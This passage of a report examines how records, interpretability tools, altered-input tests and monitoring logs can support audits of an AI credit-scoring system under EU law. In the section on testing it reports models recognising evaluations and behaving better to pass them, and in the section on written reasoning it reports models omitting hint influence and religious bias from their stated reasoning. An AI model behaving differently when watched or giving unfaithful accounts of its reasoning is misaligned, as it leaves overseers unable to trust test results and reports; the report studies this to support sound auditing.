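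Tracing stopped at 13 points, including the models that rank the posts and the values of 30 weights that turn their predictions into a score. The published code sets all of these weights to zero, and the zeros are replaced when the system runs. An auditor can therefore see which reactions the system predicts, such as likes and replies, but not which ones raise a post's score.

X also uses its language model, Grok, to label posts as spam, violent or low quality, and stores each label for reuse. Bekavac and Mayer point out that running Grok again on the same post might produce a different label, so even publishing the model and its instructions would not let an auditor reproduce the decision. The auditor therefore needs the stored label as evidence. For the same reason, the bank should keep the summary that the scoring model received instead of relying on regenerating it.

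The audit also found 36 references to settings in old code that the current system no longer reaches. Without checking for this, it would have reported those references as further gaps. Logs from the running system would have shown which code was in use, but X's release contained none, so the audit cannot establish which mechanisms are active or how strongly they act. A market surveillance authority examining the bank could demand the missing values and logs.

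Anyone tracing an outcome might have to demand records from several companies. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, argues that systems of AI agents break up the evidence in three ways. Many small choices replace one identifiable decision, the records of those choices end up with different agents and companies, and it becomes unclear who was responsible for which choice. Solozobov scored four types of system against six kinds of evidence that a complete record should contain. Systems of fixed rules supplied five of the six by design, and systems of agents supplied none in full. This is one author's analysis, which uses a scheme from the same author's earlier papers and does not measure real systems.

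The bank's system is closer to a type that Solozobov gives a middle rating, in which a model produces a score and a fixed rule acts on it. In these systems, the evidence tends to fail where the score passes to the rule, because different teams log the two in different formats and keep the logs for different periods. If the vendor has deleted the score and the bank's log shows only "refused", an investigator cannot tell whether the applicant missed the cut-off by one point or by 60.

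Mahale addresses this by requiring either that one company is responsible for the whole trajectory, or that every company involved records the same identifier for it and the documentation names who holds which part. The vendor cannot arrange a shared identifier alone. If the company that hosts the language model logs the request under its own identifier, the investigator has to match its entries to the bank's by time, and many other requests may have arrived in the same second.

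## What can records prove when the model itself cannot be explained?

Suppose the bank, the vendor and the company that hosts the language model hand over every record they have of the refusal. An investigator could use these records to pursue four questions:

| Question | In the case of the applicant who scored 540 | What records contribute |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Which data, summary, model version and cut-off led to the refusal? | The answer, if the log is complete and honest |
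| Which component mattered? | Would the applicant have passed if the summary had included the second income? | The material for a rerun |
| Why did the model compute that output? | Why do these inputs give 540 and not 620? | The numbers, but not what they mean |
| What will the system do on new cases? | How will it treat the next self-employed applicant? | Past cases, from which a tester has to generalise |

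An investigator can use a good log to establish what happened without understanding the model. To find out which component mattered, the investigator also has to replay the run with one step changed.

The question of why the scoring model computed 540 is harder, even though the investigator may have all the data. A computer can reproduce every intermediate number from the model file and the stored inputs. Janssen leaves explainability outside the test of whether a record can answer a question, because it is not a finding about a particular event. But the test requires only that some procedure could work out the answer from the record, and such a procedure may well exist for "why 540?", since the model file and the inputs determine the score. The difficulty is that nobody knows how to write that procedure, and more logging would not help.

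### How far has interpretability got?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have spent years looking for such procedures. They try to break a neural network into components that people can understand, and to describe how these interact to produce its behaviour. Two leading teams have now moved away from doing this for whole models. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reported that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems. On 3 December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, and now favours work that could improve safety within about 18 months.

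According to Lindsey, investigations of AI misbehaviour often depend on which factors in the context drove a decision, and a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text can suggest an answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes such a tool, built from two copies of the model under study. The first copy turns a list of internal numbers into a description in ordinary language, and the second tries to rebuild the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so a description that omits important information should score badly.

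At the bank, a tool like this might indicate that the language model had represented the second income internally but left it out of the summary. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training does not directly reward true descriptions, and they used other methods to check their case studies. Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The bank's vendor could not use such a tool on a language model it reaches over the internet, because the tool needs access to the model's internal activity.

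Some researchers are more hopeful about the original programme. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread its early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the last layer of one well-known image model. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same model size and training data, they could make sense of 99% to 100% of them. Cammarata thinks people can now understand most neurons in models with trillions of parameters, but calls the essay a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, knowing what each neuron responds to is only a first step towards explaining how the neurons combined to produce a particular score.

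### Would two analysts give the same explanation?

A vendor might still try to put an interpretability result in its technical file. Annex IV requires a description of the system's general logic and an assessment of the technical measures needed to help people interpret its outputs. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested whether such evidence would hold up if a second competent analyst examined the same model with the same tool.

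The experiment applied circuit discovery to GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. Circuit discovery searches a network for a small set of connections that accounts for one behaviour. Here the behaviour was completing sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a coin to", where the right answer is "Anna".

An analyst looking for a circuit must choose a search method, a way of switching connections off, a measure of success and several other settings. Mahale identified seven such choices, took every option from published software, and fixed the analysis plan before running the combinations. One of the seven search methods crashed on the software's own standard task, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit under a selection rule set in advance. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement like one a provider might file, for example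 that the behaviour arises in the model's early layers and involves many components.

The main result is the flip rate, the share of pairs of combinations that lead to different statements. If N combinations produce a statement and n of them produce a particular one, the rate is

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / N(N − 1)

where the sum runs over the different statements. If three analysts out of four say "early layers" and one says "late layers", three of the six possible pairs disagree, so F is 50%.

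Mahale found a flip rate of 73.2%. The most common explanation, which attributed the behaviour to early layers and many components, came from 41.1% of the defensible combinations. The second most common, from 28.5%, attributed the same behaviour to late layers and few components. Mahale proposes that a provider should file an explanation only if at least 80% of the defensible combinations agree on it, or more under a stricter standard, and the most common explanation fell far short of that threshold.

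No single choice accounts for the disagreement. Even when everyone uses the same measure of success, the flip rate is 59.4%. It falls to 27.1% if the statement mentions only the layers and only circuits of the same size are compared. That is probably the fairer figure, since circuit size depends heavily on the selection rule, but more than one pair in four would still disagree about where in the model the behaviour arises. The circuits also were not interchangeable descriptions of one mechanism, since knowing which sentences one circuit completed correctly gave Mahale almost no information about which ones another would.

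Among circuits of the same size, statements based on the circuits were more stable than statements based on random sets of connections, so these figures do not show that circuits are worthless. The 73.2% also gives every combination equal weight, whereas real analysts would probably favour a few conventional settings and so might disagree less often. The study covers one small model and one task, and Mahale had planned but not yet run a replication on a second model. Agreement between analysts would not be enough either because, as Mahale notes in the work on replay, two analysts could reach the same explanation every time and both be wrong about the cause.

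### Can a model's written reasoning serve as the record?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. A vendor that logged this text would have an accurate record of what the model wrote, but not necessarily an explanation of the answer, because the text may leave out what determined it.

Researchers can measure how often this happens by asking the model the same question with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the written reasoning acknowledges it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises a 2025 evaluation in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

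Young extended the test to 12 models with published weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. It also varied with the kind of hint, and was 53.9% for hints that appealed to the user's own opinion. These figures are approximate, because deciding whether a text acknowledges a hint requires judgement. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

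Which text the vendor keeps makes a large difference. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* examined the reasoning and the final answer separately in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the result. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports these shares:

| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

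A vendor that logged only the answers would therefore have lost the evidence in more than half of these cases. The shares come from keyword matching, so a text that repeats the hint with no admission of its influence can still count. This helps explain why the shares look better than some of Young's rates.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) used a task closer to real lending than multiple-choice questions. Language models acted as loan officers on 2,500 synthetic applications, to which the researchers added one sentence about the applicant's religion, leaving the finances unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision changed, the written reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of responses. In one pair of responses, the model described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable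 problem for one version of the applicant and as outweighed by creditworthiness for the other. A reader who saw only one of these responses would have had no reason to doubt it.

Written reasoning may be less useful with newer models. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

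The text is still worth keeping because it can suggest possible causes to test. If the instruction to provide only the main source of income appears in the language model's reasoning, the investigator can restore the old wording to test whether the change affected the output. The absence of any such mention doesn't rule out the instructions as a cause.

### What does rerunning logged applications add?

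Arcuschin and colleagues found the effect of religion by changing the input and comparing decisions, without having to trust the model's own explanation. The bank can do the same with its log, and the results will describe its real customers.

For example, a tester takes 1,000 logged applications from a poor district, replaces the postcode with one from a prosperous district, and changes nothing else. Suppose 52 refusals become approvals and eight approvals become refusals. Changing the postcode then reversed 60 decisions, or 6%, and raised the approval rate by 4.4 percentage points. If the postcode had no consistent effect, the reversals should split roughly evenly, and a split of 52 to eight would almost never arise by chance. The bank can also look up the 52 customers and reconsider their applications, which it could not do with invented test cases.

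The tester has to decide what changing "only the postcode" means. Payslips also carry an address, so changing the application form alone leaves the old postcode in the documents that the language model reads. If the tester changes the documents too and has the language model summarise them again, the comparison needs reruns with nothing changed, as any replay does. Using the stored summaries avoids these reruns but tests only the scoring model.

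The count shows that decisions depend on the postcode, but not how. The scoring model may have learned that more borrowers in the poor district default, or it may use the postcode as a stand-in for ethnic background. Either explanation could produce 60 reversals. The vendor needs to know which is right before repairing the system, because if it removes the postcode, the model may get the same information from the applicant's employer or bank branch.

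A tester also finds only the dependences that somebody thought to look for. Arcuschin and colleagues reduced this problem by having a language model read a sample of applications and suggest features that might matter. For each feature, their method created two versions of each application and tested whether decisions shifted in one direction. Across lending, hiring and university admissions, it found effects that earlier manual studies had missed, such as those of writing formality and Spanish fluency. A dependence that neither a person nor the language model suggests would still go unnoticed.

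### Why might good results not carry over to use?

Even if the postcode test had produced no reversals, the bank could not conclude that the postcode never matters. If an event does not occur in n random cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. For 1,000 applications that is 0.3%, so a bank that handles 100,000 similar applications a year could still have up to about 300 whose outcome depends on the postcode.

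Even this limit holds only if future applicants resemble the logged ones. The vendor trained the scoring model on salaried employees, and its results on them are little evidence of how it will perform on the self-employed. A recession could also change how likely applicants with a given balance are to repay. Someone with only test results has to wait for new cases to see how the model responds to such changes, though understanding its computations might make it possible to predict the response.

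Testing is even less reliable if a model behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested. When Anthropic evaluated Claude Sonnet 4.5, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. According to Nanda and colleagues, the model had become better at recognising evaluations and choosing the most ethical action to pass. Anthropic's researchers identified a pattern of internal activity associated with recognising a test and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate rose to roughly 8%, even though the subtraction only partly suppressed the effect. A complete, authentic record of the first evaluation would have shown only the 0%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found internal signs, in an audit of the later Claude Opus 4.6, that the model had recognised tests without saying so in its output.

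This is less of a concern for the bank's scoring model, which receives a row of numbers that probably contains few signs of a test. The language model reads whole documents, and a payslip made out to "Jane Sample, 1 Test Street" might reveal the test. Real logged applications contain fewer such clues, which is another reason to use them, but altering an application can introduce new clues if the changed details do not fit together.

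### What does the law require the bank to explain?

Under Article 86 of the AI Act, a person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The Act does not require anyone to describe the model's internal mechanism to the applicant. The right covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most listed high-risk systems, even if a human took the final step. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. As explained earlier, the right probably cannot be used against the bank yet, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

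Data protection law already provides a similar right for fully automated decisions. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer asked how the check had worked but received little explanation. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she did receive suggested that her credit was good, which contradicted the result.

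The Court held that the company must give the customer a concise, easily understood explanation of the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. The customer must be able to understand which of her data the company used, and how. The Court added that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result.

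The bank could provide that kind of explanation by rerunning the applicant's case. It might write: "Your score was 540. The system did not count your second income of €900 a month. With that income included, your score would have been 620, and we would have approved the loan." To do this, the bank needs the stored inputs, the model file and the cut-off, but it does not need to know why the model gives the second income that much weight.

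However, many changes could have raised the same applicant's score above 600. The bank might say that a smaller loan would have done so, which puts the responsibility on the applicant, and leave out that a different postcode would have too. Both statements would be true of the model. An authority can check for such omissions if the bank has kept enough to repeat the test with changes the authority chooses. Records also let an authority compare the explanation with what the system did, which matters when the two conflict, as they apparently did in the Austrian case.

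The Court also limited what a company can withhold as a trade secret. If Dun & Bradstreet considers some of the information protected, it must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot rule out access in advance in all cases involving trade secrets. So the bank's vendor could not end the applicant's inquiry by declaring the scoring model confidential, though the applicant might never see the model file.

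Most of these demands can therefore be met without interpretability:

| What the law asks for | What the bank or vendor can use |
|---|---|
| The AI system's role in the decision (Article 86) | The bank's procedure, the cut-off rule, and the log of any human review |
| The main elements of the decision (Article 86) | The logged inputs, the summary and the score |
| Which personal data the company used, and how (C-203/22) | The logged inputs, design documents and altered-input tests |
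| The system's general logic (Annex IV) | The vendor's account of its design choices |
| Measures that help people interpret outputs (Annex IV) | An assessment of the available tools and their known limits |

The Court's phrase about the principles "actually applied" is difficult to interpret. A strict reading includes the patterns that the scoring model learned in training, which the vendor may not know. The Court's suggestion about different data supports a less strict reading, because it accepts information about what the result depends on. Courts have not yet settled how much more a company must disclose when its model is a large neural network.

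### Are records and tests enough, or should the model be interpretable?

Meeting these legal demands may not be enough to justify using an opaque model for credit decisions. The argument that it is enough starts from how institutions already oversee experts. Caputo says outsiders need to understand both the substance of an official decision (the reasons, evidence and assumptions behind it) and who is responsible for it. Records can establish responsibility without any insight into the model. For the substance, Caputo would rely on the audits that accompany the dossier, and treats verification through interpretability as a more speculative future possibility. Kroll's view that outsiders can judge a system by its purpose and design, even if nobody can follow its computations, also supports this argument.

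An authority can act on the 52 reversed refusals now, whereas it might wait years for an explanation of the scoring model. Testing can also be better evidence than an explanation, because a convincing explanation can leave out what decided the case, as the results on written reasoning show.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, takes the opposing view in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). Rudin argues that a simplified explanation of a complex model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would make the model unnecessary. If an explanation agrees with the model for 90% of applicants, it is wrong for one in ten, and applicants can't tell whether they are in that group. Rudin would rather developers build models whose workings people can follow.

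Rudin disputes the common objection that simple models are less accurate, arguing that the difference is often negligible for structured data with meaningful features, such as income, age and number of missed payments. One model in the paper predicts whether someone will be arrested again using three short rules about age, sex and past offences, and is about as accurate as the proprietary COMPAS tool. Rudin therefore proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require companies that sell black boxes to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

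For the bank's scoring model, Rudin has the better argument. The model's inputs are mostly a table of numbers, and a points table could show why the applicant scored 540 and what score any future applicant would get. The points table could still be unfair, or inaccurate for the self-employed, but a reviewer would see that it used the postcode without having to think of testing for it. A vendor that prefers a neural network should at least have to show how much more accurate it is.

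Rudin's argument is weaker for the step that reads payslips and tax returns, because nobody has a short list of rules that does this well. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) tries to extend the approach to language models, and points out that two models with indistinguishable accuracy can give contradictory explanations for the same input because their training runs differed. Its training method therefore fixes a shared library of concepts in advance and expresses each output as the sum of their contributions. Different training runs still produce different models, but an analyst reads them all in the same way. This removes one source of disagreement between analysts, though a fixed library could still lack the concept that mattered.

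The vendor can get much of the benefit without waiting for such models. It could have the language model list each income with the page it came from, then pass the list to a points table. A loan officer with the tax return could see that the second income was missing, and the points table would show how many points the applicant lost as a result, even though nobody could explain why the model had missed that income.

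## How do records support monitoring after release?

A loan officer who rereads one refused application may notice that an income is missing, but reading cases one at a time is a poor way to notice that a system's error rate has gradually risen over a year. To detect that, someone has to collect many cases, find out how each one ended, and compare the results with the vendor's pre-release measurements. The AI Act gives this job to the vendor, but the bank holds most of the data.

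### What must the provider monitor?

Article 72 of the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Post-Market Monitoring, Information Sharing and Market Surveillance*) requires the provider of a high-risk system to set up and document a monitoring system proportionate to the technology and its risks. The provider must "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime, so it cannot just wait for complaints. The provider must be able to judge from the data whether the system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on data governance, human oversight and accuracy. In Ferrario's account, the conformity assessment sets a baseline and monitoring tracks whether the system keeps to it.

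Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. According to Recital 155, in Mishcon de Reya's *EU AI Act & UK AI Principles Navigator*, providers should use what they learn from monitoring to improve their systems and correct faults in good time. The recital specifically mentions systems that keep learning after release.

The Article is weaker on where the data come from, because it says deployers "may" provide them and so does not oblige the bank to hand over anything. Article 26, in the European Commission's text, requires deployers to inform providers "where relevant". But it also treats a bank's monitoring duty as met if the bank follows financial governance rules, and it is unclear whether that covers passing data to the vendor. A separate sentence requires any deployer with reason to think the system presents a risk to stop using it and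 to tell the provider and the authority without undue delay. That may happen a year after the damage. The vendor would do better to specify in the contract which data the bank will send, how often and in what form.

The provider must base its monitoring on a written plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. The Act originally required the Commission to issue a binding template for the plan by February 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment that postponed the high-risk duties, replaced this with guidance that includes a template, due by 2 September 2027. Recital 41, in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, calls the template voluntary and says that dropping the binding version lets providers tailor monitoring to their own organisation. Without a binding template, however, an authority may receive plans it cannot easily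 compare. If the Commission issues the guidance on the deadline, vendors of credit-scoring systems will get the template three months before they need a finished plan.

The dispute over whether Articles 73 and 86 already apply extends to Article 72, which is in the same chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a tracker of technology regulation, treats Article 72 as having applied to AI in regulated products since 2 August 2026. The same objection holds, since no rule classifying those products as high-risk applies yet. A further obstacle is that providers would have to evaluate compliance with requirements that will not bind them until August 2028.

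### What would the process look like at the bank?

Article 72 sets no schedule, sample size or threshold for action. A reasonable plan for the credit-scoring system might have six steps:

1. Log each application. The entry holds the inputs, the summary, the score, the decision and the hash of the configuration, along with any override by a loan officer and the reason for it.
2. Join each entry to its outcome. A year later, the bank's loan ledger shows which borrowers have missed three payments. The same application number has to appear in the ledger and the log, and the log has to have survived that long.
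3. Compare the results with the baseline. Suppose the technical file gives a 5% error rate, meaning that 5% of approved borrowers missed three payments within a year. The bank has to count errors in the same way, over the same period.
4. Investigate any gap. The vendor splits the errors by type of customer, branch and configuration, then replays some of the cases.
5. Correct the fault, for example by restoring an old instruction or retraining the scoring model.
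6. Update the documentation with the new test results, and record whether the correction was a substantial modification.

The fifth step can create more work in the first four. In an example from Ferrario, a hospital uses an AI system to prioritize emergency patients, and an outbreak of respiratory disease brings in many more older patients than the developers had planned for. The provider retrains the model overnight for about a month, while the hospital's own engineers make further changes. Accuracy stays stable, but the system's explanations for its decisions become useless to the clinicians, some of whom stop trusting it. A monitoring plan that tracked only accuracy would have missed this problem.

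### Is a rise from 5% to 6.5% real?

Suppose the bank finds that 6.5% of recent borrowers have missed three payments. The documented rate was 5%, but the gap may be chance. The standard error measures how far a rate typically strays from its true value because of the luck of the sample. For a true rate p and n cases it is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Only labelled cases count towards n, meaning those with a known outcome. With p at 5%, the same gap of 1.5 percentage points looks very different in a large sample and a small one:

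| Labelled cases | Errors expected | Errors found | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 100 | 130 | 0.49 points | 3.1 |
| 100 | 5 | 6 or 7 | 2.2 points | 0.7 |

If the true rate were still 5%, only one or two in every thousand samples of 2,000 cases would show a gap this large. About one in four samples of 100 would show it, so the vendor would have no reason to act on it. For the same gap to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a result seriously, the sample needs about 850 labelled cases. A small bank that approves 50 loans a month would take 17 months to approve that many, plus the year it takes for each outcome to arrive.

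The calculation overstates how significant the gap is because it treats the documented 5% as exact. If the vendor measured it on 2,000 cases, that figure has its own sampling error, and the gap shrinks from 3.1 standard errors to about 2.0. An authority therefore needs to know the size of the original test as well as its result. The formula also assumes that borrowers default independently, which is false if, for example, they all worked at a factory that closed.

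Frequent checking makes false alarms more likely. If the vendor examines a new batch every month and reacts whenever the error rate exceeds the baseline by two standard errors, it has roughly a one-in-four chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing has changed. With very large samples, the vendor may also react to real changes that are too small to matter. In a sample of 100,000 cases, for example, a rise from 5% to 5.2% is 2.9 standard errors. The plan should therefore specify in advance how large a gap would count and how sure the vendor has to be that it exists.

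### Have the applicants changed, or their behaviour?

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two possible causes of a real rise in errors. Covariate shift is a change in the characteristics of the people the system is used on, such as an increase in self-employed borrowers at the bank. Concept drift is a change in the relation between those characteristics and the outcome. In a recession, for example, borrowers with the same income and savings might default more often.

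Either can produce exactly the same headline figure:

| | Self-employed share of borrowers | Errors, salaried | Errors, self-employed | Errors overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 20% | 4% | 9% | 5% |
| Covariate shift | 50% | 4% | 9% | 6.5% |
| Concept drift | 20% | 5.5% | 10.5% | 6.5% |

In the second row, the model's accuracy for each group has not changed. The vendor's best response is probably to train it on data from more self-employed people, for whom it has always been less accurate. In the third row, the old repayment data have become misleading for everyone, so the vendor needs recent data, and retraining on more old loans would not help.

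The bank can see the share of self-employed applicants rise in the log on the day they apply, but it cannot see concept drift until borrowers start missing payments. Diagnosing either one depends on the log recording employment type, or on the bank keeping documents from which someone can work it out later. The vendor also has to rule out a change in the system itself, such as a reworded instruction or an unannounced update to the language model. Comparing error rates before and after each change of configuration hash will help the vendor check for the effects of a reworded instruction, but not those of an unannounced model update.

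### What about the people the bank refused?

Suppose a bank receives 10,000 loan applications and approves 6,000, and 300 of those borrowers default. The bank knows of 300 mistakes, which is 5% of the loans it approved. If it refused someone who would have repaid, that mistake never appears in the loan ledger. Anywhere from zero to 4,000 refusals could be mistaken, so the error rate over all applications is between 3% and 43%.

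The measured error rate can even improve as the system gets worse. Suppose the reworded instruction, which makes the language model leave out second incomes, pushes 1,000 of the 6,000 successful applicants below the cut-off, and 80 of these would have defaulted. The bank now approves 5,000 people, of whom 220 default, so its error rate falls from 5% to 4.4%. A vendor that watched only the error rate would see an improvement, even though the bank had turned away 920 people who would have repaid.

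The bank could learn about mistaken refusals by lending to a small random sample of applicants just below the cut-off. It would lose some money on the extra defaults and learn little about applicants with much lower scores. The bank can also see how loans turned out when a loan officer overrode a refusal, but officers pick the applicants they believe in, so the other refused applicants would probably repay less often.

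Some checks don't need outcomes. In the example, the bank's approval rate drops from 60% to 50%, which would be visible in the log within weeks. Someone could then compare a few dozen summaries with the original payslips and find the missing incomes long before the first loan was due for its one-year check.

### What has medicine learned from monitoring?

Medicine has monitored its products for far longer than banks have monitored AI. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* argues that those who monitor medical AI can learn from drug safety monitoring, which covers some commonly prescribed drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands. The comparison also suits a scoring model that nobody can explain, because drug regulators can detect a side effect without knowing how the drug causes it, if they receive enough usable reports.

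Reports on medical AI in the United States have not been very usable. Babic and colleagues examined the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database of reports on malfunctions, injuries and deaths involving medical devices. They looked at 823 AI devices and found 943 reports between 2010 and 2023. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them. The makers of these two may simply be more conscientious about reporting, so the counts don't show that their products are worse than the rest. The database also does not record how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate a rate of reports per use.

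Many reports left out basic facts, and did so more often than reports on medical devices in general:

| Missing from the report | AI devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| When it happened | 32% | 21.9% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The missing location is a serious loss because a device that works well in one hospital may fail in another with different patients. The classifications were also unreliable. Only two reports concerned deaths, and the text of both indicated that the device was not to blame. About 91% of the reports were classified as "malfunction", a category designed for hardware. The category does not fit covariate shift and concept drift well, because the software may be running exactly as built. A patient or nurse who sees one wrong reading cannot know that the device has become less accurate for a whole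 group.

A log of every use would supply the missing totals and much of the missing context. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, propose a common format for one, called MedLog. They modelled it on syslog, the protocol through which many kinds of computer equipment record events in a shared form. Each call to a model creates a record with nine fields, which would translate to the bank roughly as follows:

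| MedLog field | At the bank |
|---|---|
| Header | The time, the server and an identifier for the event |
| Model | The version of the language model or scoring model |
| User | The program or loan officer that called it |
| Target | The applicant |
| Inputs | The documents and instructions, or the account data |
| Internal artifacts | Retrieved data and any written reasoning |
| Outputs | The summary or the score |
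| Outcomes | The decision and, later, the repayments |
| Feedback | A loan officer's correction or comment |

The software opens a record when the call begins and adds to it as information arrives. This suits lending, where the last information may arrive a year later. Noori and colleagues accept that outcomes will often be late, incomplete or stored in another system, and they would record how strong the link is between output and outcome.

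A 2026 revision reports on pilots in four places. The most instructive was in an intensive care unit in Bern, where a model warns of failing circulation or breathing. Doctors had complained of frequent alarms just after patients arrived. The log showed that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour, at about the same rate whether or not the patient later deteriorated, and the hospital stopped sending those alarms to doctors. The pilot covered every step from complaint to correction, although the log only measured a problem that doctors had already noticed.

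The log also revealed a fault that the doctors could not have seen. Among patients within eight hours of deteriorating, the model's average risk estimate fell from 0.18 when the last laboratory result was under two hours old to 0.01 when it was over 22 hours old. The model had partly learned that doctors order fewer tests for patients they are not worried about. A score could therefore fall, and look reassuring, only because the data were old. The developers had tested for this problem before release and found a minor effect, but their test excluded time points with missing measurements, where the problem is worst. The bank's month-old account balance could do similar harm, and the vendor could check for this if the log recorded the age of the data.

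At Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York, the pilot logged 2.9 million predictions of whether patients would miss an appointment. The model predicted that patients would miss 31.7% of evening appointments, but they missed 58.5%. Evening appointments made up only 0.07% of the predictions, so this error barely affected overall accuracy. They involved a different mix of departments from daytime appointments, which suggests covariate shift. During severe weather, the share of missed appointments rose by about 5.5 percentage points, and the model became noticeably worse at telling who would attend. This looked more like concept drift, because people who would normally have come stayed at home.

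Human responses to a system's output can be hard to interpret. In a pilot with 15 tetanus patients in Ho Chi Minh City, clinicians were more likely to ignore alerts about the sickest patients. They may have been tired of alerts or already known that these patients were very ill. For one patient, they dismissed or doubted five alerts that came less than six hours before the disease reached its most severe grade. Similarly, a loan officer's override is a reason to look at a case, but it doesn't prove that the system was wrong. A fall in overrides might mean that the system has improved or that the officers have stopped reading its output.

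Monitoring can also mislead when groups are small. In Bern, the researchers kept a running total of the difference in the model's accuracy between women and men, a method designed to detect lasting changes. In February 2026 the total briefly crossed the warning line and then fell back, probably because some of the 18-day periods included few patients. MedLog's designers also ran and analysed the pilots. The pilots provide good evidence that such a log can expose faults, but do not show that keeping one improves patients' outcomes.

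### What can the developer of a general-purpose model see?

The bank's vendor can ask the bank what happened to its borrowers, but the language model's developer has both the vendor and the bank between it and those borrowers. Article 72 does not apply to the developer, because it does not provide the credit-scoring system, but it still needs to know how its model performs in use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that what such a model can do depends on the context, the instructions, the tools and the other systems around it. The developer cannot test every combination before release.

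It could draw on three kinds of information, which different companies hold:

| Information | Who holds it | In the bank's case |
|---|---|---|
| Integration and usage data: which customers call the model, how often and with what requests | The company that hosts the model | Thousands of requests a day to summarise documents |
| Application-level use: what a product does with the output | The vendor and the bank | The summary feeds a credit score |
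| Incidents: reports that something went wrong | Whoever receives the complaint | The applicant's letter to the bank |

If the developer hosts the model itself, it has the first kind. It may be able to see the tax return, the summary and the instruction to state only the main source of income, unless its contract or data protection law prevents it from reading them. From these it could work out that the summary left out a second income. It could not tell whether the omission affected the loan decision, or whether anyone read the summary at all, because it does not see the score, the cut-off, the refusal or any later correction by a loan officer.

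A developer that has published its model's weights may have no data on how the model is used. Another company can run the model on its own servers, retrain it and sell the result, and the usage data stay with that company.

Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for Google, propose in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* that developers and hospitals divide the work of monitoring health care AI. The developer would track drift and technical stability, while the hospital using the product would check that it is safe in daily use. The researchers doubt that complaints and reports of serious harm are enough by themselves, partly because users change what they ask as they get used to a model. They also warn that organisations keep their data separate. The division makes sense, since each party would monitor what it can observe, but both would miss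 a fault that shows only when their data are combined.

Suppose an update makes the language model slightly more likely to drop the last page of a long document. A bank sees a few more complaints about refusals, an insurer sees some rejected claims, and a hospital sees discharge notes without the final prescription. Each has too few cases to distinguish a real change from chance, as with the sample of 100 loans. Together they might have enough, but they are customers of different vendors and have no reason to share their records. The developer is the only company that deals with all the vendors, and it receives none of the complaints unless its contracts require the vendors to pass them on, along with the time of each request and the model version.

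## What have investigators reconstructed after incidents?

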